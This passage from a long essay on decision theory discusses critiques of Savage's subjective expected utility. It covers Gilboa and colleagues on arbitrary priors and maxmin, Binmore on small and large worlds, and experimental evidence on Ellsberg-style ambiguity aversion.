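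Gilboa and colleagues do not object to a prior over a limited state space, especially if the person has met similar problems before, but they reject a prior over the grand state space. This point became central only as they revised the paper. In the second version, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) listed three tenets instead of four and left the grand state space to a footnote, because it played little role in economic models.

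### A consistent delusion

Their example of consistent but irrational belief is a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He maximises expected utility given this belief, and when he fails his preliminary exams he updates by Bayes's rule:

P(gifted | fails) = P(fails | gifted) × P(gifted) / P(fails).

Since P(gifted) is 1, P(fails) equals P(fails | gifted), so P(gifted | fails) is also 1. The student concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him, and he may satisfy all of Savage's postulates throughout.

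Savage's postulates don't forbid certainty about such things. A Bayesian might add a rule that does, but it would do little for this student. If he starts out 99.99% sure of his genius and grants that failing is twenty times as likely for an ordinary student as for a gifted one, he is still 99.8% sure after failing his exams.

Gilboa and colleagues think beliefs differ from tastes, which nobody has to defend, though economists had been treating the two alike. A person can like or dislike the smell of tobacco without being irrational, but can't rationally believe that smoking is harmless. In their 2009 article they compare Savage's postulates to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a malevolent person can follow by being equally cruel to everyone. The principle is worth having, but it needs a rule about how to treat people, just as consistency needs a rule about evidence.

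### The argument against an arbitrary prior

Once beliefs have to answer to evidence, it matters what happens when the evidence runs out. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A belief is fully rational only if the person can justify it with data and with logical, statistical or mathematical reasoning.
2. In many problems, the available data and reasoning don't single out a probability.
3. Anyone who adopts a single probability in such a problem has therefore chosen it arbitrarily.
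4. If another probability would have led to another decision, the decision is arbitrary too.
5. But anyone who refuses to adopt a probability must violate one of Savage's postulates, since his theorem supplies a probability to everyone who satisfies them all.

So there may be no perfectly rational choice, and the person has to trade coherence against justification.

The most obvious way to resist the second premise is to treat possibilities as equally likely when one knows nothing that favours any of them. Gilboa and colleagues test this on someone who is about to attend a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and doesn't know whether the words refer to enzymes, grammatical structures or algebraic groups. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the probability that all cydophines are abordites is 1/2. But one can also list four possibilities, in which cydophines are a kind of abordite,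 abordites are a kind of cydophine, the two never overlap, or being one implies nothing about being the other. Treating these as equally likely gives 1/4, and the person knows nothing that favours one list over the other.

Gilboa and colleagues explain that equal probabilities seem sensible for a coin or a roulette wheel because either a physical mechanism makes the possibilities symmetrical, or dividing them ever more finely leads to equal probabilities in the limit. War has neither feature, and people know far too much about war and peace to treat them as symmetrical. Yet past wars are not repeated trials of the same experiment, so their frequency doesn't give the chance of the next one. Most economic decisions likewise involve too much information for a symmetrical prior and too little for a statistical one. In the 2009 article, a government must decide whether to attack a country that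 may be building nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree on the probability, and it would act differently at 90% than at 20%. Few people would accept a war based on a probability that someone picked because the postulates require one.

A Bayesian can more easily resist the first premise. *Rationality of Belief* distinguishes beliefs that a person can defend with evidence, beliefs that evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and beliefs that evidence contradicts, and it calls only the last kind "irrational". An arbitrary prior over war is of the second kind. Yet the paper also says that a Martian who knew nothing about wars on Earth would be "simply irrational" to put their probability at 50%. By the paper's own classification, that is too strong. The argument supports only the more modest claim that an ungrounded prior is less than fully rational, which leaves open whether the alternatives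 do any better.

### Why a larger state space doesn't supply a prior

Schmeidler had earlier asked readers to compare two coins. You have tossed one 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger hands you the other. You will probably give heads a probability of 1/2 for both, but that number doesn't show that you have a good deal of evidence about the first coin and none about the second.

A Bayesian can record the difference between the coins by adding each coin's unknown bias to the states. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior over all biases. For the coin she knows, ten further heads in a row would raise the probability of heads on the next toss only from 0.5 to about 0.505. For the stranger's coin, the same ten heads would raise it to about 0.92. So she distinguishes between the coins by how readily she would change her mind.

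This is a good reply, but Gilboa and colleagues answer that it moves the problem to the larger state space, where the uniform prior over biases needs its own justification. A stranger who hands you a coin may well have chosen a biased one. The choice of prior matters less after enough tosses, because people with quite different priors come to agree, but a government deciding whether to go to war has no comparable series of trials to learn from.

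The grand state space is the extreme case. Suppose Jones bases his 0.3 probability of high inflation on fifty years of price records. In the grand state space, each state specifies what those records show. Jones's prior must therefore cover every record he might have found, together with every future that might have followed it, and it must represent what he believed before he saw any of them. He can use the actual records to update that prior to 0.3, but he can't use them or anything else he might learn to choose the prior, because the states already include it all.

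This argument, unlike Savage's warning about the number of plans, applies even to his ideal person, who could list every state and still have no reason to prefer one prior to another. The problem is less severe in a small world, where information left out of the states can guide the choice of prior. Jones, for example, can leave the price records out of his states and use them to choose his probabilities.

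### Preferences that don't exist yet

Many economists would say that this is irrelevant, because Savage derives probabilities from choices. If a person's choices satisfy the postulates, she has a prior, whether or not she can explain it.

Gilboa and colleagues accept this for some choices. A driver who fastens her seat belt only on the motorway may discover from her own behaviour that she thinks serious accidents are more likely there. But suppose someone offers Bob a bet on whether there will be a nuclear war in Asia within five years. Bob has no preference yet, and it would be odd if he did. He has to think about how likely the war is before he can say whether he wants the bet, so his probability can't come from his choice. The choices that reveal beliefs before such thinking tend to be familiar ones, for which the person could also have looked up the frequencies.

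Shafer had likewise held that people construct their preferences as they think. Gilboa and his co-authors add that some of the postulates can help them do so. If Bob has a reason to prefer one act to a second, and a reason to prefer the second to a third, transitivity gives him a reason to prefer the first to the third. The sure-thing principle, P3 and P4 can extend his preferences in similar ways. Completeness, the part of P1 that requires a ranking of every pair of acts, never gives him a reason to prefer anything. In the working paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) imagined a policymaker whom an expert has persuaded to accept all of Savage's axioms. She now believes that she ought to have a probability for a warming of at least two degrees over the next five years, but she has no more idea than before what it should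 be.

There are two familiar arguments that people who violate the postulates will suffer for it. One is that a bookmaker could sell them a series of trades that is certain to lose money. *Rationality of Belief* replies that such people have mistaken a stage in a series of trades for a final outcome, and that in real life they would notice long before they were ruined. The other is that evolution weeds out bad choosers. This argument is most convincing for choices that recur, such as judging whether meat has gone off, and much less so for global warming. But when choices recur, people usually have the evidence to form a probability anyway.

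### Counting the conceivable acts

Even where a person does have preferences, the postulates cover far more of them than anyone could observe. How many more depends on where the states come from. If someone draws a ball from an urn of red, blue and yellow balls, the three colours are natural states. With two possible payoffs, there are 2³ = 8 bets on the colour. An experimenter can offer all of them, and everyone can see which colour was drawn.

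But in many decisions, what happens depends on what the person does, and nothing in the problem supplies the states as the urn does. The analyst then has to construct them by listing every way acts might lead to outcomes. Savage's advice to Drèze about separating acts from states leads to this construction. Suppose Aumann's husband must choose between surgeons A and B, and the only outcomes are that his wife lives or dies. A state specifies what would happen with each surgeon, so there are 2² = 4 states.

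| Act | She would live with either | She would live only with A | She would live only with B | She would die with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose surgeon A | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| Choose surgeon B | lives | dies | lives | dies |
| A merely conceivable act | lives | dies | dies | lives |

For Savage, every way of assigning an outcome to each state is an act, so there are 2⁴ = 16 acts. They include the one on which she lives in every state, which Savage told Aumann he was prepared to contemplate. The postulates require the husband to rank the two acts in each of the 120 possible pairs, although he actually faces only one of those pairs.

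With m available acts and n outcomes, there are nᵐ states and n to the power nᵐ conceivable acts. Adding a third surgeon and a third outcome, partial recovery, gives 3³ = 27 states and 3²⁷ conceivable acts, or about 7.6 trillion. These acts form roughly 2.9 × 10²⁵ pairs, and the husband faces only three of them. Gilboa and colleagues describe the conceivable acts as outnumbering the available ones "by two orders of magnitude". They evidently mean two rounds of exponentiation, since the ratio is far larger than a hundred.

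There are too many pairs to ask about, and some of them include an act that nobody could offer. If surgeon A operates and the wife lives, the husband never learns what would have happened with B. The act in the last row of the table saves her exactly when the two surgeons would have had the same result. Nobody could ever tell whether that condition held, so nobody could offer him the act, and no choice of his could show how he ranks it.

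This matters for economists who value Savage's postulates as claims about observable behaviour. *Rationality of Belief* gives the example of Mary, who leaves one job for another. An analyst can model her decision with many state spaces, depending on whether the states include her future salary, her colleagues, her employer's finances or the link between effort and promotion. Saying that Mary satisfies the postulates then means only that her choice is consistent with them in some state space, which is a weak and perhaps empty claim.

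If the postulates are advice, they don't have to concern observable choices, but they do have to persuade the person being advised, and constructed states make that harder. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a woman who would rather bet on either side of a fair coin than on either party winning the American presidency in six years. No probability fits these preferences, since each party's chance would have to be below 50%. Showing her that she also violates the sure-thing principle requires combining the coin and the election into four states.

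| Bet | Democrat, heads | Democrat, tails | Republican, heads | Republican, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | wins | loses | wins | loses |
| Democrat | wins | wins | loses | loses |
| Republican | loses | loses | wins | wins |
| Tails | loses | wins | loses | wins |

The bets on heads and on the Democrat have the same result in each of the two outer columns. Swapping "wins" and "loses" in those columns turns the bet on heads into the bet on the Republican, and the bet on the Democrat into the bet on tails. Since she prefers heads to the Democrat, the sure-thing principle requires her to prefer the Republican to tails, but she doesn't.

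She may follow all this and still think the violation is less irrational than making up a probability for an election six years away. That seems reasonable, although her case is a weaker example of the problem than the husband's. Both the coin toss and the election will take place, so she will eventually know which of the four states occurred, whereas the husband will never know which state occurred in his case.

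### Two standards of rational choice

On this account, someone who has to decide without a justified prior has two options. She can leave some acts unranked and fall back on a default, such as common medical practice or staying at peace, or she can rank everything by a cautious rule that violates the sure-thing principle. In the published version of *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) combined the two. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that she is wrong.

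In the working paper they had compared this to the law. A criminal court acquits by default unless the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court has no such default and must find for one party even when the case is close.

Formally, the person has a utility function and a set of priors instead of a single one. Writing E for the expected utility of an act under a given prior, the two standards are:

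- *Unanimity*: choosing f over g is objectively rational if E(f) is at least as high as E(g) under every prior in the set.
- *Maxmin expected utility*: choosing f over g is subjectively rational if the lowest value of E(f) over the set is at least as high as the lowest value of E(g).

In the 2009 article, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but might cause some itself. Suppose adding it is worth 10 utiles if it is safe and −10 if it isn't, while leaving it out is worth 3 either way. Some of her experts put the probability that the vaccine is unsafe at 0.1 and others at 0.4.

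| Act | Expected utility if P(unsafe) = 0.1 | Expected utility if P(unsafe) = 0.4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vaccine | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it out | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Which act is better depends on which experts' probabilities she uses, so neither choice is objectively rational. Under maxmin she leaves the vaccine out, because that is worth 3 utiles, while the expected utility of adding it could be as low as 2. (The formal theory also admits every prior between 0.1 and 0.4, but here the lowest expected utilities are always at 0.1 or 0.4.) If leaving it out were worth only 1 utile, adding it would be better under every prior, and she could defend the vaccine to both groups of experts.

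The maxmin rule departs from expected utility because it can favor hedging. Suppose one bet pays 1 utile if the vaccine is safe, another pays 1 if it is unsafe, and the official's priors for safety now range from 0.1 to 0.9. Each bet has a lowest expected utility of 0.1, so she is indifferent between them. But half of each bet pays 0.5 whatever happens, and she prefers that to either bet alone. Under ordinary expected utility, combining two equally good bets in this way never produces a better one.

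In Gilboa and colleagues' model, the objective ranking may be incomplete but otherwise satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, while the subjective ranking is complete. Two axioms, consistency and caution, connect the rankings. Consistency requires the person to prefer whatever she can justify preferring. Caution requires her to choose a sure thing over an uncertain act unless she can justify ranking the uncertain act at least as high. Together with some background conditions, these axioms imply that a single utility function and a single set of priors produce both rankings, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by maxmin.

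The worst-case rule depends mostly on Caution, which is hard to derive from the complaint about arbitrary priors. Gilboa and his co-authors call Caution a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people find worst-case reasoning too extreme. If they drop Caution and require the subjective ranking to follow the ordinary rules of expected utility, the person picks one prior from the set and acts on it. An official who settles on 0.2 and adds the vaccine can't prove that she is right, but no one can prove her wrong, so it seems an arbitrary prior can be acceptable by the paper's own definition of subjective rationality.

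A range of priors is often easier to defend than a single prior, but someone still has to choose its ends, and that choice needs grounds too. If the range stops at 0.4 and one more expert says 0.6, the lowest expected utility of adding the vaccine becomes −2, so one outlying opinion can decide the matter. Gilboa and colleagues grant that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and compare deciding this to choosing a significance level in statistics.

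### What it costs to leave the axioms

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made the best-known reply on the Bayesian side. According to Bonanno's *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*, the journal's editors hoped the paper would start a debate, and the same issue included the 2009 article by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. "Ambiguity" here means uncertainty without known probabilities, and the standard evidence that people dislike it comes from Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which many people preferred bets with known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that anyone who treats these choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. They added that the "beliefs" in theories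 of ambiguity aversion have no useful rule for updating.

The example of the woman with the coin and the election shows how this happens. Suppose she follows the maxmin rule, her priors for a Democratic win range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the coin is fair and independent of the election. A bet that pays 10 utiles on heads is worth 5 to her, while the same bet on either party is worth 3. She holds the bet on heads. A friend who has seen both results offers to tell her only whether they "match", meaning heads with a Democrat or tails with a Republican.

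If the Democrat's chance is p, the chance of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Given a match, the chance of heads is ½p ÷ ½ = p. So if she hears that the results match and updates each of her priors by Bayes's rule, her probability for heads changes from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the bet is worth only 3. If she hears that they don't match, the chance of heads is 1 − p, which has the same range, so the bet is again worth 3.

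Suppose she can exchange the bet for 4 utiles. She would refuse before her friend speaks but accept afterwards, whatever he says. If she can foresee this, she will give up as much as 1 utile to avoid hearing him. This can't happen to someone with a single prior, because the bet's value today is the average of its values after each report, and those values can't both be lower than their average.

She could avoid the reversal by deciding now to keep the bet and sticking to that decision. But after hearing that the results match, she would still have to give weight to what the bet would have paid if they hadn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs is also about attending to things that can no longer make a difference.

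The Bayesian can add that any choice maxmin recommends between two acts is one that someone with a single prior from the set could also make. Suppose maxmin selects f over g, and take the prior in the set under which g does worst. Under that prior, f does at least as well as its own lowest value across the set, which is at least as high as g's, so f is at least as good as g. The official who leaves out the vaccine acts just like someone who believes the probability of harm is 0.4. The Bayesian can argue that she might as well adopt that figure and avoid the trouble with information.

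Gilboa and colleagues concede much to this line of thought. They call the sure-thing principle "eminently rational" and give it up "with a heavy sigh", only where a decision is unavoidable and the alternative is to invent a probability. They therefore weigh the drawbacks of the maxmin rule against those of inventing a probability. How serious maxmin's drawbacks are depends on the case. The official would be foolish to avoid a vaccine trial for fear that its results might widen her range of probabilities, and maxmin has more chances to go wrong in a decision with several stages than in a single choice.

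Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offered an explanation of Ellsberg's results that doesn't require changing the axioms. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have arranged them in his own favour, so people learn to be wary, and they stay wary in experiments where nobody is cheating. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, Ellsberg's results are no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. But the case against arbitrary priors doesn't depend on those results, because the woman who can't assign a probability to the outcome of a distant election need not suspect anyone of fixing it.

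Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, took a position between the two sides. He agreed with the Bayesians that theories of ambiguity aversion had failed to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational, but argued that a rational person without clear probabilities should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. On his account, robust choice depends on context, so it may legitimately violate the Bayesians' consistency axioms.

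In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They accepted that the Bayesian method leaves basic questions unanswered, such as what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler had called for a theory of belief formation because of this gap, so the two sides disagreed mainly about what a person should do without such a theory.

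## 2007 to 2017: Binmore on large worlds, and the experimental evidence

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler wanted a theory of how people should form their beliefs. Binmore thinks Savage already had one, though Savage left it out of his axioms and it works only in small worlds. Binmore set out this reading in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), developed it in the book *Rational Decisions* (2008) and restated it in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). He argues against the view that a rational person always decides by Savage's theory. He does not object to statisticians who use a prior because similar priors have worked well in similar problems.

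### How Alice gets her prior

Binmore agrees with Gilboa and his co-authors that Savage's axioms require only consistency. Alice, the character in his examples, can satisfy them while betting at roulette as if the ball were more likely to land on certain numbers, because she feels lucky that day. Binmore complains that economists nevertheless treat the probabilities derived from the axioms as the degrees of belief that the evidence makes rational, which would be the same for everyone.

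He also asks why consistency should matter so much. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Binmore's answer is that consistency gives Alice a way to test her gut feelings. On Binmore's reading of Savage, she should go about it like this:

1. She imagines every course that events might take.
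2. For each one, she asks what probabilities her gut would give her after she had lived through it.
3. She checks whether all these judgements fit together, which at first they probably won't.
4. She adjusts them until they do, taking account of how confident she is in each.

Binmore calls this "massaging". Suppose Alice is considering a used car, and her first impression is that it has a 0.6 chance of being sound. She thinks a mechanic is as likely to pass it as to fail it. After a pass she would raise the chance to 0.9, and after a fail she would lower it to 0.5. These judgements conflict, because the average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7, not 0.6. If she trusts her views about the mechanic more than her first impression of the car, she raises 0.6 to 0.7, and her judgements then fit the following table.

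| | Mechanic passes it | Mechanic fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Car is sound | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Car is unsound | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The table is her prior. If the car passes, Bayes's rule gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, but Alice had settled on 0.9 before she had a prior. The rule only saves her from having to remember her verdict on every possible report. Binmore finds it ironic that Bayesians usually work in the opposite direction, starting with a prior and calculating later beliefs from it. Often that prior treats all possibilities as equally likely, on the assumption that Alice began in complete ignorance. In his account, Alice constructs the prior last, using everything she knows or can foresee.

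This partly answers the complaint that priors are arbitrary, since Alice's prior is as well grounded as the judgements she built it from. But building it takes a lot of work. If twenty inspections are possible, and each may have gone well, gone badly or not yet taken place, Alice could be in any of 3²⁰ situations, or about 3.5 billion. A statistician would cover them all with a formula, perhaps by assuming that the inspections are independent once the car's condition is fixed. Binmore would accept such a formula if it had a good record, but using it would replace the review of Alice's judgements rather than complete it.

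In science, the review can't properly begin because nobody can list the possible futures. Binmore points out that no one would blame Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add up. He takes the same view of macroeconomics and finance, where his main example is the credit crunch of 2007 and 2008.

Without the review, there is less reason to follow Bayes's rule. Suppose that Alice thinks a brake fault more likely than a gearbox fault, and that either would make the car fail. When it fails, the rule divides both probabilities by the probability of failing, so a brake fault must remain more likely. But she had hardly considered that the car might fail. Now that she does, she realises why the seller kept her off the hills during the test drive, and she suspects the gearbox. Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again in such a case, and that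 nobody can say in advance where her new thinking will lead. If she had worked through the possibility of failure beforehand, she would have had no reason to change her mind about which fault was more likely.

Binmore uses Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" both for events like this one, which Alice had listed but not thought through, and for events she had never thought of. More time to think would have helped her with the gearbox, but it would not have helped Newton much with the speed of light.

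### The comparison with Euclid

Binmore compares Savage's axioms with Euclid's. Euclid's geometry implies that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and a Greek surveyor measuring a field would have found no exception, because the curvature of the earth adds only about a millionth of a degree on a field of one square kilometre. But a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the pole has three right angles, or 270 degrees. Euclid's axioms work in the small world he made them for, but applying them to the whole globe means treating the earth as flat. Kant thought we could be certain of Euclid's geometry without evidence, and Binmore accuses modern Bayesians of making the same mistake about Savage's axioms.

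The comparison with geometry is a good warning against applying axioms in new settings without checking them, but it doesn't show that Savage's axioms fail in large worlds. Surveyors can measure a large triangle and find that one of Euclid's axioms is false on a globe, but nobody can test axioms of rational choice by measurement in this way. Savage's ideal person, who thinks instantly and without effort, could satisfy the postulates in a world of any size. Binmore objects that real people can't do the work that would make their consistency worth having.

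### What Savage called ridiculous

Binmore presents all this as Savage's own view. According to the abstract of *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage rejected the idea that all worlds can be treated as small, calling it both "ridiculous" and "preposterous". Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (2012), also read him as ridiculing the use of his theory for problems of uncertainty and ignorance.

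Savage actually ridiculed only the idea of making a single plan for a whole life, because of the work it would take. He was prepared to look before leaping if it didn't take too much time or cost too much, and he added that there are "innumerable bridges one cannot afford to cross" in advance. He doesn't suggest in this passage that probabilities become meaningless in a large problem.

The passage also doesn't mention massaging, although Binmore says Savage was referring to it. Binmore's better evidence is that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in 1957, described Savage's view as a cycle of making snap judgements, checking them for consistency and modifying them until a genuine prior emerges. Savage also did this himself in Paris, where he revised his answers to the Allais gambles after Maurice Allais showed him they were inconsistent. So Binmore's account is a plausible description of how Savage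 thought people should arrive at a prior, but it isn't what Savage was calling ridiculous.

Binmore also believes that Savage wrote the second half of his book for large worlds. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) add that Savage recommended that people in large worlds use minimax regret, a rule that picks the act whose worst shortfall from the best available act is smallest. Savage himself, however, presented that half mainly as an attempt to justify other statisticians' methods from within his own theory.

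Games cause a further difficulty. Binmore counts a game as a small world "almost by definition", presumably because its rules specify everything that can happen. But Savage named chess as a problem beyond our power, and chess ought to be a large world by Binmore's own test, which is whether it is feasible always to look before you leap. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) note in *Homo Heuristicus* that chess has an optimal solution, but no mind or computer can find it. Savage was warning only about problems like this, where the list of possibilities is complete but far too long, and not about problems like Newton's, where the available list was incomplete.

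Much of Binmore's argument survives without the appeal to Savage. If a prior deserves trust only after someone has reviewed the possible futures, then no one has a trustworthy prior about the next revolution in physics. As Binmore allows, a good record in similar problems can replace the review, so his argument is strongest where people have neither. It doesn't follow that Savage's theory is invalid for large problems, and Savage didn't say it was. He advised cutting large problems down to small ones.

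### An ideal for people who fall short of it

The obvious Bayesian answer is that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. No one believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs, but contradictions are still faults, and the ones we notice are worth removing. Similarly, Alice can't check 3.5 billion situations, but she may do better by checking three.

Savage's son made a related case in his commentary for Probability Management. He was answering *Radical Uncertainty*, in which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King criticised the use of Savage's approach beyond small worlds and recommended narratives. The son agreed that it is naïve to model a large world as if it were small, but compared the theory of small worlds to arithmetic and the large world to accounting. An accountant has to know that 1 + 1 = 2, though knowing it isn't enough to make someone an accountant. His model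 of good practice is William Perry, a mathematician who became US Secretary of Defense. Asked whether he had ever built a mathematical model to solve a hard problem at the Pentagon, Perry replied that there had never been enough time or data, but that his training made him think about things differently. One man's recollection is weak evidence that such training improves decisions, but it does show how modest this defence is, since Perry used the theory as an education and not as a way of calculating what to do.

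Binmore would probably reply that Alice can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. She could also have repaired her beliefs about the car by keeping 0.6 and lowering her confidence after a pass from 0.9 to 0.7, since the average of 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6. If the mechanic is very reliable, this leaves her worse informed than before she noticed the conflict. A complete review would have included everything else she knows about mechanics, but a partial one may not. In a large world she also can't tell how much she has left to review, because her count doesn't include the possibilities she has missed.

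The reply is fair, but Alice did gain something. She learned from the conflict that her opinion of the car depended on her opinion of the mechanic, so she could find out whether he is any good. She didn't need a complete prior for that. Binmore is happy to keep Bayesian decision theory as a modelling tool, perhaps the best available, and asks only that Bayesians stop calling it the sole rational way to decide, a position Savage's son could accept too.

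Binmore disagrees with Gilboa and his co-authors about how to represent Alice's beliefs when the massaging fails. They would give her a set of priors. He sees no reason why half-finished massaging should produce anything so tidy, and has proposed extending the theory with upper and lower probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment suggested that people don't follow Savage's theory even in small worlds, where it is supposed to apply. In one version, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and its colour determines the outcome of four bets.

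| Bet | Red | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | wins | loses | loses |
| K | loses | wins | loses |
| L | loses | wins | wins |
| M | wins | loses | wins |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would prefer J to K and L to M. Anyone who prefers J to K because they think it more likely to win must think red more likely than black. But L and M both win on white, so anyone who prefers L to M for the same reason must think black more likely than red. No single prior fits both choices, but the maxmin rule does, since the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 with J, 0 with K, 2/3 with L and 1/3 with M.

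Most later experiments confirmed Ellsberg's prediction, commonly finding ambiguity aversion in 60 to 70% of choices, but the figures vary a good deal. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, list earlier results ranging from 10% of subjects in a 1968 study to 15 out of 19 in a 1979 study. In the 1979 study, the number fell to 6 when the known chance of winning dropped from 1/3 to 1/4.

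Binmore admits that Ellsberg's world seems about as small as a world can get. He suggests that the experimenters made it large by how they framed it, above all by letting subjects suspect that someone was manipulating the draw. With Stewart and Voorhoeve, he designed an experiment to remove that suspicion, using cards instead of balls. An experimenter counted out the cards in front of the subjects and put them through a shuffling machine, and one of the subjects turned over the third card from the top. A computer later picked two of each subject's 24 choices to be played for money in the same way.

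The experimenters varied the proportion of red cards to estimate, for each subject, the chance of red r₁ at which J and K are equally attractive and the chance of red r₂ at which L and M are. The sure-thing principle requires r₁ = r₂. Someone who follows this principle and considers black and white equally likely will have r₁ = r₂ = 1/3. Someone who judges each bet by the worst possible mixture of black and white will have r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1/2. The experimenters used three questions to place each figure in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2, so each subject's pair fell into one of 64 cells.

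About a third of the pairs fell in the four cells around r₁ = r₂ = 1/3, compared with the one in sixteen expected from random answers. The worst-case rule did very badly. Binmore and colleagues had expected more ambiguity aversion, so they ran two further versions in London to see whether the wording of the bets, or a way of hedging between them, had hidden it. Ambiguity aversion stayed modest. In the model that best fitted the London results, subjects basically followed the sure-thing principle but sometimes strayed from it. They kept to their underlying preference 90% of the time when it favoured the known odds and 80% when it favoured the unknown ones. A model without this bias towards the known odds was rejected at the 10% significance level but not at the 5% level.

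Their figures are low partly because they called a subject strongly ambiguity averse only if r₁ was below 1/3 and r₂ was above it. If they had looked at r₁ alone, 53%, 68% and 73% of the observations in the three versions would have qualified, much as in other studies. The stricter test seems better. A subject who is indifferent at exactly 1/3 still has to land on one side of it, so a test that uses only r₁ will count some neutral subjects as averse.

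Charness and colleagues instead let subjects choose which unknown colour to bet on. They showed 272 students in California a series of envelopes, each with 36 slips of paper. Between 9 and 14 of the slips were red, and the rest were green or blue in an unknown proportion. For each envelope, the student chose a colour and could win $10. A neutral student bets on green or blue when there are fewer than 12 red slips and on red when there are more than 12. In a second experiment, 132 subjects chose between red and a colour the experimenters had picked for them.

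| Attitude | Subject picks the colour | Experimenter picks the colour (first round) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 164 (60%) | 66 (50%) |
| Ambiguity averse | 22 (8%) | 31 (23%) |
| Ambiguity seeking | 32 (12%) | 10 (8%) |
| No coherent pattern | 54 (20%) | 25 (19%) |

Ambiguity aversion was almost three times as common when the experimenters picked the colour, as one would expect if some subjects feared a stacked deck. Even then, only 25 of the 132 subjects were averse in both rounds they played. The version published in 2013, *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, again reports a large neutral majority and few averse subjects.

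Charness and colleagues also let subjects from the first experiment discuss their choices in pairs before choosing again. Ambiguity-neutral subjects tended to persuade partners who had sought ambiguity or shown no pattern, but not partners who were averse to it. In pairs of one neutral and one averse subject, nine people moved from aversion to neutrality and ten moved the other way. Savage had changed his mind when Allais showed him his inconsistency, but these averse subjects were no more likely to change theirs than their neutral partners were.

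In both studies, someone who dislikes ambiguity can hedge against it and so look neutral. With 10 red balls out of 30, a subject who is free to choose between black and white can toss a coin and have exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mixture. Paying for one randomly selected choice can have a similar effect, since betting on black in one question and white in another gives an even chance of holding either bet. This kind of hedging requires subjects to treat their separate choices as a single problem, and Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in their experiment did so. Binmore and colleagues had anticipated the objection and removed the separate bets on white from the third version of their experiment. Ambiguity aversion was still slight, although a more complicated hedge remained possible.

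Another explanation is that the subjects were wary of people who knew more than they did. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that somebody else knows the mixture in a typical Ellsberg experiment, and that it is sensible to avoid betting against such a person. Chen found that subjects preferred the ambiguous bet when the experiment removed this imbalance but kept the ambiguity.

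The evidence gives some support to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who had explained Ellsberg's results by a habit of suspicion, and less to Binmore's distinction between small and large worlds. A subject who suspects cheating has to consider a few more states, but that hardly makes the world too big to examine. Binmore has no measure of a world's size that is independent of how people behave in it, so he risks calling a world large whenever expected utility fails there. He also concedes that even in a small world, expected utility predicts reasonably well only if the experimenter screens out people who fail some other test of rationality, such as giving the same answer when a question is reworded.

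These experiments can't show how to make a decision like going to war. The subjects had a complete list of colours, a fixed prize and firm limits on every probability, and a government deciding on war has none of these. Even if every subject had been neutral about the cards, that would show only how they behaved, and someone who declines to assign a probability to the outcome of a war could still be right.

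### Savage's problem and the equal split

Brighton and Gigerenzer use two examples to introduce what they call "Savage's problem". A manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible for a 12-ounce can of soup can work out the best shape by geometry and safely claim that no other shape uses less. An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system can't safely claim that its design is the best, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. Savage's problem is the danger of using methods made for problems like the can to draw conclusions about problems like the aircraft, where an answer can be optimal for the problem as written down and still do badly in the world. Brighton and Gigerenzer are mainly concerned with learning from samples, as when an animal infers where food is likely to be from where it has found food before.

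The best-known test of this idea comes from finance. Harry Markowitz, a student of Savage's, showed how to choose the combination of assets with the best balance between average return and risk. The method is reliable if the investor knows the average returns and how the returns vary together, but in practice she has to estimate them. For 25 assets, she needs 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances, or 350 figures in all. For 50 assets, she needs 1,325.

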